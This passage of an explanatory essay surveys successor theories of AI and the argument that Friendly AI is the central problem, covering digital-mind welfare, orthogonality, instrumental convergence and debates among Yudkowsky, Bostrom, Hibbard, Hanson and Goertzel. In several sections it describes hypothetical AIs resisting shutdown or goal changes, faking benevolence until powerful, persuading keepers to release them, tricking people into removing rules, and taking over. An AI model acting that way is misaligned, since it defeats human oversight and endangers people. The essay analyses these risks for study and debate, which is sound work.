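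*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2021) gives a more exact argument for the claim about welfare. It offers several reasons to expect that a conscious mind running on computers could get far more well-being than a human being from the same resources. People can copy a program in minutes, so a digital population could grow as fast as factories supply hardware. Each mind might cost less to run than a person costs to feed, house and nurse, and on fast hardware it would live through more experience in every calendar year. Designers could also make minds that are content with cheap virtual goods, feel happy most of the time and never get used to their pleasures. They might even create pleasures more intense than a human brain can produce.

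Suppose, for illustration, that a digital mind needs a tenth of the resources a person needs, runs 100 times as fast, and gets twice as much well-being from each hour it experiences. The same resources would then yield 10 × 100 × 2 = 2,000 times as much well-being in digital minds as in human ones. Utilitarians want the largest total of well-being, whoever has it, so they seem bound to conclude that every resource that now supports a human being should go to digital minds instead. Even if there is only a 1 per cent chance that computers can feel anything, the expected ratio is still 20 to 1.

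*Eigenism* (2026), a proposal for an ethics that covers both humans and AIs, presents this reasoning as a temptation and rejects it. It adds that replacement would not require violence, because people could stand by while cheaper digital workers eroded human influence.

Shulman and Bostrom distinguished a "super-beneficiary", which gets more well-being out of the same resources, from a "super-patient", whose interests count for more than a person's equally strong interests. The 2,000-fold figure depends only on super-beneficiaries. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel discusses higher moral status in *Superhuman Moral Standing*. If people matter because they can reason, flourish or feel pleasure, a being with vastly more of one of these capacities might matter more. But he notes that these accounts are probably best stated in an egalitarian way, which weakens the inference. For example, few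 people who think human dignity comes from reason also think a brilliant logician has more dignity than anyone else.

In 2015 Larry Page, a founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of prejudice, calling him a "speciesist" for objecting to digital minds taking over. The philosopher Peter Singer had used the word since the 1970s for people who discount an animal's suffering because of its species. The argument is that if a digital mind can suffer and hope as a person does, discounting it because it is made of silicon is no more justified than discounting a person because of their skin colour. Musk may since have moved towards Page's view. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was a "great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main one. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the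 Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace people.

Accepting Page's principle does not commit anyone to replacing humans. If equal interests deserve equal weight, human interests deserve it too, and opponents of racism do not think it acceptable to replace one race with a happier one. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten used the comparison with racism against the successor theorists, arguing that hardly anyone would find it strange to shun a person who intended to replace all Chinese people with robots, so it should not seem strange to shun someone who intends to replace everybody. Anyone who argues from the charge of prejudice to replacement must also show that the successor would be better, which requires the claim about intelligence or the claim about welfare.

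The British philosopher Bernard Williams denied that the preference is a prejudice. In his essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006), he argued that human beings value things from within human life and have no cosmic viewpoint to consult. He imagined benevolent and fair-minded aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought the right response to a human being inclined to agree with them was "Which side are you on?" Samuel takes a similar line, saying that value is always value to someone. But people have used loyalty to their own side to excuse a great deal of cruelty. This reply may well show that human beings are entitled to defend themselves, as Bostrom thought in 1998. It can't persuade someone who wants to know what would be best impartially, so it doesn't answer the argument from the greater good.

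### Which successor

Even an impartial person has no reason to welcome every possible successor to humanity. If the machines that replace humanity have no experiences, they have no welfare, so a speciesist who favors humans over them wrongs nobody. Only someone who valued problem-solving ability for its own sake, even with nobody to enjoy the solutions, would welcome them. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would be scarcely better, since it would have no reason to create happy minds. A successor that suffers would be the worst. Designers who can make a digital mind 2,000 times as efficient at producing happiness could use the same methods to make one equally efficient at producing misery.

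The people who expect the most from digital minds have the most to gain from care about which ones arrive, so even enthusiasts for successors have reason to give that care priority. Suppose a future with human beings in charge is worth 1, one with a flourishing digital civilisation 1,000, and one with unfeeling machines zero. If careless development has a 1 per cent chance of producing the flourishing civilisation and otherwise produces unfeeling machines, its expected value is 10, and an impartial gambler would prefer it to keeping humans in charge permanently. But work that raised the chance to 50 per cent would raise the expected value to 500. If careless development also had a 2 per cent chance of producing a civilisation whose suffering is worth −1,000, its expected value would fall from 10 to −10.

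The three claims therefore have different implications for whether making superintelligence benevolent should come first. Someone who thinks any powerful intelligence is good in itself can leave its goals alone, but someone who cares about total welfare can't. The charge of prejudice settles whose interests count, but not how to build a mind that will respect them.

Faggella requires a worthy successor to be conscious and to have what he calls autopoiesis, the capacity to keep developing itself and opening up new kinds of experience and value. Neither condition involves human beings. A developer who wanted to meet them would need to know how to tell whether a machine is conscious, and nobody does yet. In *AI After Us*, Robert Wright (2026) and Faggella discussed which kinds of succession to avoid and how Faggella's view differs from accelerationism. The astronomer Martin Rees attaches a similar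 condition in *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, an episode of Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory.

An essay from the research organisation Forethought argues for handing over to reflective AIs, which would revise their values in response to careful philosophy, rather than to AIs that lock in something close to the values people have now. Designers would also have to make an AI that reflects well and continues to do so as it rewrites itself.

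In *Friendly AI: A Dangerous Delusion?* (2012), de Garis argued that nobody could guarantee the behaviour of machines so far beyond their makers, so a Cosmist has to build them and accept the risk. Verdon is closer to de Garis than to Faggella, since he trusts the general direction of the universe and wants speed. If de Garis and Verdon are right that effort can't change the result, giving Friendly AI priority is pointless. But that is a reason to doubt that the work would succeed, not evidence that humanity's replacement would be good, and someone who believed it might just as well become a Terran.

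Sutton's position is harder to classify. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him comparing AIs to children and asking whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he saw nothing sacred in human DNA. Patel objected that kinship proves little, because the Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand the future to a generation of Nazis. He suggested treating AIs as good parents treat children, letting them choose their careers but teaching them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach. Patel thought there weren't, but said this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education.

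Sutton then agreed that people try to teach children general principles. He added his own principle that change should be voluntary and not imposed on others, which he called "a very important point". This is a large concession, because the principle rules out most of the ways a superintelligence might take over. Developers who wanted to follow it would have to build machines that wait for consent.

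### The people who are already here

Many defenders of humanity also begin with consent. Nearly all of the roughly eight billion people alive want to go on living, and most have never heard of the successor view. At drinks after the New York symposium, a biologist told Samuel that people should let AI direct its own evolution and, through it, humanity's, and that only a select group of human beings would survive. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if none did, because AIs learn from human writing and the human spirit would therefore survive in them. But people who want to go on living don't get what they want when an AI learns from their writing.

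Sutton, a successor theorist, answers that most people have never had much say in anything on this scale, including who controls nuclear weapons. He also thinks that humanity's record is poor and that people should not feel entitled to the future just because they got here first. His complaint about power is fair, but it would be odd to conclude that people who have no influence over nuclear weapons have no right to object to being bombed.

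The better answer is that succession need not harm anyone. Every generation dies and leaves the world to others whose values it would find strange, and people don't consider that an atrocity. If people came to prefer artificial heirs to biological children and died in comfort at the usual age or later, humanity could end without a single involuntary death. Moravec's retired humans are heading toward something like this. Such a succession satisfies the interests of the living as long as they choose it freely, without manipulation or economic pressure that leaves them no alternative. It also requires a superintelligence that causes no involuntary death or alteration, which is how Yudkowsky described a Friendly AI in 2001. People who accept succession only on these terms have therefore put Friendliness first, at least while there are human beings to protect.

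Some people would object even to a painless transition. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports meeting people in San Francisco who see rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes available. She objects that this would leave little room for human self-determination. This concern about who decides would remain even if everyone lived for ever. The philosophers Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humanity as a whole has absolute intrinsic value and that people should preserve it. They would consider a successor only if a catastrophe such as an incurable virus were about to end the species anyway, and they would want it to keep and hand down what was valuable in human beings. But they ground humanity's value in the fact that humans are sentient, conscious and rational, and a successor theorist can point out that machines might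 one day be all three.

Attachment to particular people doesn't have this weakness. Parents who could exchange their daughter for a cleverer and happier child would refuse because they love her, and they wouldn't think they were making a mistake about total welfare. *Eigenism* builds on the related idea that individuals, human or artificial, matter most to a community when they bring something irreplaceable to it, and that new minds come to matter by joining its life. On this account, a trillion contented strangers running on computers do not outweigh the people they displace merely by being more numerous.

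Successor theorists can reply that these ties protect only people now alive and those they care about, perhaps down to their grandchildren. Humans living ten thousand years from now will be strangers to everyone alive today, and some people say they feel no closer to them than to a civilisation of machines. Others feel closer, and hope that human languages, stories and ways of loving will continue. Neither attitude looks like a simple error. But successor theorists who give this reply concede a good deal, because they accept that any replacement should wait until no one loved by people alive today is left to suffer from it.

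The conflict may also be smaller than one would expect from the 2,000-to-1 ratio. Shulman and Bostrom, who did not recommend replacing anyone, compared giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital super-beneficiaries, and giving humans one part in 10,000 and the digital minds the rest. To a utilitarian, the last option is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. Most humans might also like it nearly as much as owning everything. If digital minds made the economy a million times larger, one ten-thousandth of it would be a hundred times what humanity has today.

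Torres thinks no such arrangement would last, because in a world run by posthumans, biological humans would be useless and would use up resources that their superiors could put to better purposes. Whether posthumans would keep humans anyway depends on what the posthumans want. A superintelligence whose only goal was to maximize total well-being would take back the last ten-thousandth as soon as it could, because even that small share would support a great many digital minds. A superintelligence would leave the share alone only if its goals gave it a reason to, and its designers would have to give it such goals before it became too powerful for them to correct.

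## The argument that Friendly AI is the central problem

A superintelligence that leaves human beings their share because its designers gave it a reason to is one case of a more general point. Whatever anyone hopes the future will contain, the first superintelligence will need goals that lead there. Yudkowsky and Bostrom built their case for the priority of Friendly AI on this. Neither of them set it out in numbered steps, but it comes to something like the following:

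1. A superintelligence will largely determine the future. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thought the first one could quite possibly bring about almost any outcome and defeat any attempt to stop it.
2. It will act on whatever goals it has. Yudkowsky (2006) argued in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter that appeared in 2008, that nobody can infer what an AI will do from what it is able to do.
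3. Good goals will not appear in it unless someone puts them there. Yudkowsky had told the Extropians as much in September 2000.
4. People probably cannot correct a wrong first attempt. "Get it right the first time" was one of the assumptions that Yudkowsky asked designers to make in *Creating Friendly AI*.
5. So the goals must be right before that point. Bostrom called the choice of a top-level goal "of the utmost importance".

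If these claims are all true, every other good depends on getting the superintelligence's goals right, including an end to disease, a galaxy of happy digital minds, and the greater good, whatever that turns out to be.

### Power and goals

The claim about power depends on how much intelligence can do. Yudkowsky thought people underestimate this because the word "intelligence" makes them compare one person with another. They picture a starving professor with an IQ of 160 and a billionaire with an IQ of 120, and conclude that intelligence doesn't count for much. But that comparison leaves out chimpanzees, none of which has ever run a company or held a professorship. Guns are also a product of intelligence, which people overlook when they say that intelligence is no match for a gun. Early humans had no real claws or armour, and an observer would have seen no hint that they would one day drive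 tanks.

Bostrom listed things a superintelligence would probably invent soon after it arrived, including weapons able to disarm a nuclear power, self-reproducing space probes and precise control over human moods. With inventions like these it could kill other agents, persuade them to change their behaviour or block their actions. He doubted that people could confine it to an isolated computer with only a text connection, because it might talk its keepers into letting it out. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, thought people might be no more able to negotiate with it than chimpanzees are with people.

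They also gave two reasons to expect the change to be sudden. One was self-improvement of the kind Yudkowsky expected from a seed AI. The other was what they called "computing overhang". If computers keep getting cheaper for decades before anyone works out the software for general intelligence, there will already be enough hardware to run vast numbers of copies when someone does. AIs could then outnumber people soon after the first one works, and each might think thousands of times faster than a person.

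Many people doubt that superintelligence will emerge so quickly. Besides making the toll bridge comparison, Yudkowsky argued that the stakes justify preparing for it anyway. An AI that runs a city's traffic puts a few million lives at stake, while a superintelligence would put billions at stake. By strict arithmetic, a 0.1 per cent chance of a superintelligence should therefore count for as much as the certainty of a traffic AI. He said he was not a strictly arithmetical utilitarian, but he thought people should consider the stakes as well as the odds when deciding what to prepare for.

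Knowing that a machine will be powerful is not enough to predict what the future will be like. In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky parodied the usual reasoning with an argument that the size of a cheesecake depends on the cook's intelligence, so a superintelligence could make cheesecakes as big as cities, and therefore the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The argument never establishes that the superintelligence would want to make them. People skip the same step when they argue that we should build AI because it could save millions of lives, or that we shouldn't because it could wipe out humanity.

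It is easier to predict what an agent will bring about if you know its goal. When a friend drives you to the airport in a strange city, you can't predict the turns, but you can predict that you will end up at the airport. Similarly, nobody can say what a superintelligence will invent, but if its only goal is to make paperclips, you can be fairly sure that it will make a lot of them.

Yudkowsky concluded that any AI that acted coherently in the real world would choose its actions by their expected results. He considered an AI with no goals, which always took the first option in alphabetical order. Its actions would cancel one another out, and if it could rewrite its own code, it would soon destroy itself. His conclusion still allows for minds with untidy goals. Bostrom pointed out that human drives compete and change with circumstances, and that a person may have no top goal.

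### "An arbitrary piece of source code"

The Extropians' thread *Why would AI want to be friendly?* contains a direct reply to the objection from the greater good, although nobody there had stated the objection in full. A reader named Jon Reeves suggested asking instead why an AI would want to be unfriendly. Exterminating or enslaving several billion people would take a lot of time and energy, even for a superintelligence, and he couldn't see what the motive would be. Yudkowsky agreed that there wouldn't be one. The worry was that a superintelligence would see no particular difference between human beings and other matter, and would use them for "spare parts".

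Reeves also thought that most intelligent beings valued diversity, and asked why an AI should be different. Yudkowsky replied that Reeves could only be talking about humans, and that most humans didn't value diversity anyway. He asked how a wish for diversity would get into "an arbitrary piece of source code". Anyone who answered that diversity makes the universe "a shinier place" would have to explain how the AI came to care about shininess. Friendliness towards humans would be very simple to explain, he said, because the programming team would have put it there.

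The same argument applies to any larger purpose that might replace diversity, such as intelligence, complexity, total happiness or the greater good. A program has no reason to pursue a goal just because it is large or noble. Someone who thinks the greater good matters more than human beings has chosen a different goal for the AI, but still has to find a way to make the AI pursue it.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom gave this reply in print in 2014. They argued that people willing to sacrifice themselves and everyone else for "some 'greater good'" would still have to work hard to get something better than masses of computers evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, a then-unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Such goals may be easier to specify than anything people value, so a careless project is more likely to end up with one.

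They were answering, among others, the economist Robin Hanson, who had compared the conflict between humans and machines to the ordinary one between generations, in which the old try to control the values of the young and eventually lose. He asked whether people must be so selfish as to insist on *Homo sapiens* values for ever. The comparison misses the programmers' difficulty, because children inherit most of human nature without anyone having to design it. Parents who give up control can still expect grandchildren who laugh, grieve and fall in love, but people who give up control over a program's goals have no such assurance.

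Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways an attempt at Friendly AI can fail. In a technical failure, the programmers don't understand their own code, and the AI doesn't work as they expected. In a philosophical failure, they build what they meant to build, but it is the wrong thing and helps nobody. The objection from the greater good is that a machine devoted to human beings might be the wrong thing to build, which would be a philosophical failure. Even if the objection is right, a project devoted to the greater good is just as exposed to technical failure as one devoted to human beings.

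Yudkowsky's September 2000 reply depends on rejecting moral convergence, which he had not yet done. Someone who believes in convergence can answer his question about the source code by saying that the AI will discover the greater good for itself. Ruling out that answer requires the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012) named and defended this thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. Even without it, the reply gives anyone who expects a machine to acquire a good purpose the burden of explaining how it would.

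Yudkowsky later warned readers not to start from the result they wanted and then think up reasons for a machine to produce it. Many biologists before the 1960s had reasoned this way about natural selection, inventing elaborate reasons why it would produce the nice results they expected. They were disappointed, because natural selection does not work backward from a desirable result.

### Why indifference is enough

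Reeves's remark about the cost of extermination deserves a fuller answer than it got on the list. The later answer is that AIs with very different final goals would have reasons to take many of the same intermediate steps. Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis.

An AI whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would have reason to collect matter and energy for more computers and to improve its own program, because both would help it produce more digits. It would also have reason to prevent anyone from switching it off or giving it a new goal, because either would stop the calculation. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* predicts that a superintelligence would have all these motives, along with a desire to be as rational as possible, whatever its goals.

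Calculating pi has nothing to do with human beings, but they would get in the way of a machine with that goal. People depend on energy and materials that the machine could use, and they don't want to lose them. Muehlhauser and Bostrom pointed out that the AI would therefore correctly see people as a threat to its plans. To an AI like this, a person is "made of atoms it can use for something else". Kaj Sotala (2007), in *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered*, compared the situation to burning down a forest to build luxury housing, without any hostility toward the animals that live there.

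Extermination would take effort, as Reeves said, but the AI would weigh that effort against everything it aimed to achieve. Suppose it could calculate for a million years, and humans, if left alone, had a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping it at the start. Removing them would then save an expected thousand years of calculation, so the AI would benefit even if it had to give up several centuries of calculation to do so and humans had no resources worth taking.

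A superintelligence might lose very little by giving up the Earth, as with the small share of resources that Shulman and Bostrom discussed. Yudkowsky observed in 2001 that the Earth is a tiny fraction of the Solar System's mass, and suggested that a Friendly AI could fairly leave it to those who wanted to stay human. An indifferent AI would have no reason to accept even that small loss, though a faint concern for human beings might be enough to change its decision.

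The argument covers "almost any" final goal, but not every one. An AI whose goal was to make one paperclip and then switch itself off would have much less use for the Earth's resources, although it might still use some to make very sure that the paperclip existed. A system that never looked more than a few minutes ahead would have little reason to gather resources for later. The danger comes from machines that plan over long periods for outcomes they can always have more of, and a project to build a superintelligence that does great things for the world would probably produce that kind of machine.

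### Why the first attempt matters

In 2003 Bostrom stated the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's Gandhi example in general terms. An agent whose top goal is X judges any change to itself by its effect on X, so it won't deliberately make itself want Y if that would lead to less X.

An AI would protect a bad goal for the same reason it would protect a good one. If its goal is to make paperclips, it will predict that a kinder version of itself would make fewer of them, so it will refuse the change. Bostrom expected it to resist "with all its might" if anyone else tried to change it. This resistance helps people who get the goal right at the first attempt, but it makes a mistake hard to correct.

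The argument that an AI would preserve its goals applies most clearly to a mind with one explicit top goal, and Bostrom thought this was a good reason to build a superintelligence that way. The argument covers only deliberate changes, so an AI that rewrites itself many times could still lose a good goal by accident. Yudkowsky compared this risk to that of designing a chip with 155 million transistors that can't be fixed after it is made. Engineers guide a program through a formal proof that the design is correct, and a simpler program checks every step, so a proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. He suggested that an AI might check changes to its own code in a similar way, but he left the details open.

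MIRI thought it could be very hard to notice a bad goal while an AI was still weak, because weak AIs with many different goals would all do better by faking benevolence until they were powerful. Tests could also miss a goal that seems harmless on a small scale. An AI with the goal of maximizing human happiness may be a pleasant assistant when it can do little more than offer advice. Once it has more power, the easiest way to do this might be to rewire human brains so that people are happiest sitting quietly in jars.

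Adding restraints doesn't look much more promising. MIRI thought that a superintelligence unable to delete a rule that got in its way might build another machine without the rule or trick people into removing it. Muehlhauser and Bostrom saw some value in confining an AI during development, but they noted that if one team built and confined a superintelligence, less cautious teams would probably build their own soon after. All these difficulties are worst when an AI is already far more capable than its makers, and it is disputed whether people will first get enough practice on weaker systems.

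For Yudkowsky, getting Friendly AI right the first time meant avoiding "nonrecoverable errors" in the first version to exceed human intelligence. He considered programmer error nearly certain and counted on the AI to help correct it, so designers don't need a complete and correct theory of what is good before they start. Bostrom suggested that designers could ask a superintelligence to estimate how people would judge an outcome if they had thought about it carefully for a very long time. But the superintelligence would answer honestly, and act on the answer, only if its goals already gave it reason to.

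### What depends on each premise

The reply to the objection from the greater good depends on only two of the premises, that an AI acts on the goals it has and that good goals don't appear by themselves. The reply would hold even if AI developed slowly and people could correct it at every stage. Someone who wants an AI to serve the greater good would still have to make it do so, just as they would if they wanted it to play chess.

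The claim that this work is more important than anything else depends on the other two claims, about power and about first attempts. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the first superintelligence will determine the future, a 70 per cent chance that it won't find good goals for itself (the figure implied by Petersen's estimate), and a 50 per cent chance that nobody can correct a mistake. If these are independent, the chance that the future depends on the goals people give the machine at the start is 28 per cent (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5). The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since a machine powerful enough to determine the future is also harder to correct. If the chance that nobody can correct a mistake is only 10 per cent, the result is 5.6 per cent, which is still a lot when the whole future is at stake.

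Weakening a premise also changes what work is worth doing. If people can correct mistakes, they can build a system, watch what it does and improve it, and Friendliness becomes part of ordinary engineering. If no single superintelligence determines the future, many AIs will need decent goals, and laws and institutions will have to deal with the rest. If AIs don't consistently pursue goals of their own, their users' aims will matter more. Work on Friendliness is unnecessary only if good goals appear by themselves.

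A problem can also be enormous without being the best thing to work on. De Garis believed that attempts to control such machines were futile. If nothing people do can change the 28 per cent, their effort would do more good elsewhere. But *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) argues that influencing an AI's goals is an attractive way to improve the future, because an AI smarter than human beings will plausibly be better than they are at preserving itself and its goals. A founder who leaves money to a charity has to hope that the trustees will still care about its purpose in a century, whereas an AI that protected its own purpose would not depend on successors.

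The conclusion that every other good depends on this step is too strong, though. As Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out, some challenges will come before a superintelligence with good goals exists to help with them. A small group could use weaker AI to seize power, for example. Some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them in advance. Bostrom also worried in 2003 that the makers of a superintelligence might have it serve only themselves. They could do this without any technical mistake, so preventing it takes political work as well as good programming.

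### The comparison with other technologies in 2001

*Creating Friendly AI* ends by comparing Friendly AI with other things that people might speed up or slow down. Yudkowsky thought people made such choices badly because they were not used to thinking about existential risks and found all of them equally unacceptable. They may reject a plan that accepts a 20 per cent risk from the start in favour of one with a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all risk and a 95 per cent chance of facing a 90 per cent risk. The total risk of the second plan is 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5 per cent, more than four times as high.

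He argued for developing AI before nanotechnology because of the help a safe AI could give. He also thought AI was intrinsically safer, but his case did not depend on that. He thought AI was the only one of these technologies that people could give a conscience. A Friendly AI employed in nanotechnology could work enthusiastically on defences and refuse to design weapons. He looked forward to the day when a Friendly AI working for an advertising company refused to target cigarette advertisements.

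Bostrom made the same case by considering which technology comes first. If nanotechnology does, people have to survive it and then survive superintelligence as well. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can deal with the risks of nanotechnology for them. For example, if nanotechnology carried a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and superintelligence a 30 per cent risk, the chance of surviving both would be 56 per cent (0.8 × 0.7) with nanotechnology first and 70 per cent with superintelligence first. Bostrom wanted superintelligence "as soon as possible", but also "with great care". In this example, the advantage of building it first would disappear if hurrying raised its own risk from 30 per cent to 44 per cent or more.

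Yudkowsky also argued that faster computers reduce the intelligence researchers need to create AI, because brute force can make up for a lack of understanding. In his view, AI arrives when the intelligence required falls to the level of the best research team. People usually expected it to arrive when computing power reached that of a human brain.

He considered making an AI Friendly a problem of architecture and understanding, and saw no reason to think that faster computers would make it easier. In 2001, he thought, creating an AI took more genius than making it Friendly, so anyone who could build one could probably also make it Friendly. He joked that anyone who could build an AI on a Pentium III, an ordinary desktop chip of the time, would be vastly smarter than he was and would, he hoped, know far more about Friendliness. Later, any good hacker might be able to build an AI without knowing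 how to make it safe. If a single machine had a thousand times the power of a human brain, someone might even build one by accident. He concluded that Friendly AI should come soon after AI first became possible, and that delaying the research would not make it easier.

Yudkowsky estimated that Friendliness would need at most a tenth of the programmer-hours spent on the rest of the AI, so careless projects would gain little by leaving it out. If the rest took 1,000 years of programmers' work, Friendliness would add at most 100, and a rival who omitted it would save at most about 9 per cent of the total. He expected differences in funding and talent to matter far more. He still wanted any "controlled ascent", his term for deliberately slowing an AI's rise to superintelligence, to be short enough to keep careless projects from overtaking.

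He made an exception for a world with so much computing power that evolving programs by trial and selection worked as well as designing them. Friendliness would be harder to achieve with such methods and would take up most of the programmers' effort, so a project that left it out would win. He thought humanity might survive this with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred. The leading AI systems of the 2020s are closer to this exception than to the rule, since developers use vast computing power to train neural networks whose inner workings nobody designed by hand.

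Yudkowsky also did not expect to need many converts. In September 2000 Samantha Atkins, another member of the Extropians list, told him that he would first have to convince enough people that his diagnosis and design were sound. He guessed that he could win over 80 per cent of the people capable of contributing with the raw information, and 85 per cent by putting it more nicely. He doubted that the difference was worth a 300 per cent increase in writing time.

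Yudkowsky later abandoned the estimate of how much work Friendliness would take. In a passage Sotala quotes from the 2006 chapter, he complains that neural networks are opaque and that evolved programs may "do something else on the side". He feared that the field would end up with powerful techniques that were no use for Friendly AI "without redoing the last three decades of AI work from scratch". If so, Friendliness could take more work than everything else put together. He still wanted AI to come before nanotechnology. In 2001 he had argued against slowing the development of faster computers relative to other technologies, but he now counted faster computers as a net loss.

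Yudkowsky also lost confidence that the people who built AI would be able to handle it. In 2001 he opposed both regulating the technology and giving it up altogether. He opposed regulation partly because he expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to solve the problem. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they call for an international halt to developing superintelligence.

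## Critics who shared the aim but rejected the priority

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, called for regulation in 2003, when Yudkowsky still opposed it. Like Yudkowsky, he wanted a superintelligence that would be good for people, but he didn't think a theory of how to design one should come first. Over the next fifteen years several other critics took a similar position, some giving priority to experiments with early systems and others to problems unrelated to AI.

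### Politics before design

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky trusted the brightest researchers to handle Friendliness well. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, replied that researchers would not get to choose the goals of the most powerful AIs. Corporations and governments would own those AIs, which would run on $5 billion computers rather than the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. Corporations would build their AIs to seek profit, and governments would build theirs to seek political and military power. Hibbard thought that only a strong public movement, acting through elected governments, could make these owners protect everyone's interests. He wanted an agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules.

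Hibbard also found a gap in the design. The paper's full definition of Friendliness requires an AI to know most human beings well enough to separate what they all share from what is peculiar to each. Only a superintelligence could do that, so something else must guide the AI while it is still learning, and the paper left this to the programmers. He expected the programmers' employers to fill the gap with whatever suited them.

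Yudkowsky answered the next day that few people want to destroy the world and that the danger was someone doing it by accident. He argued that anyone who thought of superintelligence as a way to make money would lack the understanding to make it do as they intended, so people who fought over an AI's values were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". Anyone who did have the understanding could give the AI values that represented the whole species. He admitted that his theory was incomplete, and that he could not write rules that would keep a project safe unless its researchers already understood the problem well enough to write them themselves.

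This answer assumes that people who know how to build a Friendly AI will also want to share its benefits. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone who had mastered the art would use it for something "so small and mean". But a company can hire people who understand the problem and then tell them what to build.

Yudkowsky thought Hibbard was imagining a powerful tool that everybody would have at about the same time, that would enter society gradually, and whose morality a government inspector could judge from the design. Yudkowsky rejected every part of this picture. He said that if AI did turn out like that, he might write the matter off as "ordinary politics".

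Hibbard expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, because a machine, like a person, would need long experience to acquire good judgement. He thought the public would become alarmed during that time and politicians would act. He answered the objection that regulation would slow down only the law-abiding by arguing that outlaw projects would have to hide their computers and staff, while a government could spend on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1. He proposed an AI that would learn to make people happy, recognising happiness from their faces, voices and body language. That design is vulnerable to the failure MIRI later described, in which a powerful machine alters people because that is easier than improving their lives.

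Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who took part in the discussion, thought the main disagreement was about speed. A gradual approach to true AI would leave time for regulation and careful peer review, but a hard takeoff would leave no time for either. He guessed there would be a "semi-hard takeoff", which he didn't find very reassuring.

### One winner or many

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that any single AI project would pull far ahead of the rest. He and Yudkowsky argued about it in a series of blog posts in late 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, later collected. ("Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very fast.)

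Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

The nearest real case to the UberTool plan that Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team that worked on that idea for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He never said his team would take over the world, but Hanson thought that if the UberTool plan could work for anyone, it should have worked for Engelbart. Instead he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson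 concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should do any better.

He then listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap grows when success depends on a few crucial design choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. It shrinks when competitors need each other's products, share standards, or can find out what the others are doing. The first form of life seems to have wiped out every rival on Earth, but farming and industry spread with much less inequality between winners and losers. Hanson attributed the smaller inequality mainly to information leaking more easily. He advised anyone who feared a single dominant AI to promote the conditions that keep competitors close together.

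Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output helps it produce more. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. A better mouse did little to make Engelbart's team smarter, whereas an AI that improves its own reasoning can immediately use the improvement to look for the next. He also thought AI projects with different values would be less willing to share their discoveries than Engelbart had been to share the mouse with fellow scientists. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs should gain more from early success than human teams with good tools.

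The value of a head start depends on how fast the technology is growing. Suppose two projects improve at the same rate and one is six months ahead. If capability doubles every two years, the leader is about 19 per cent more capable than its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. But if the rival can copy each advance within a month, the leader is never more than twice as capable, even at the faster rate. So Hanson's case requires either slow growth or fast copying, and Yudkowsky's requires an AI that improves itself faster than its methods leak. Hanson's remedy also has a drawback, since leaks that hold back the leading project give its methods to projects that take less care.

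### Learning by building

The Singularity Institute had helped to fund Goertzel's project, OpenCog, in 2008, and he had held the title of Director of Research at the Institute. In 2010, readers of his blog told him that creating a general AI without a proof of Friendliness amounted to killing everybody, and that they hoped his work would fail. He answered that October with a post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) republished.

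The Scary Idea is that anyone who builds advanced AI without a provably safe design is highly likely to bring about the end of the human race. Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had never found a clear argument for it, so he pieced one together from four claims:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
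2. Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon lose all respect for them.
3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level.
4. Unless it starts from a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff will probably produce an AI that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

He found the first claim reasonably plausible and said nobody had argued carefully for the rest. Human values vary widely and have changed a great deal over time, which suggested to him that they are fairly robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very clever person, and he expected progress to that point to be somewhat gradual.

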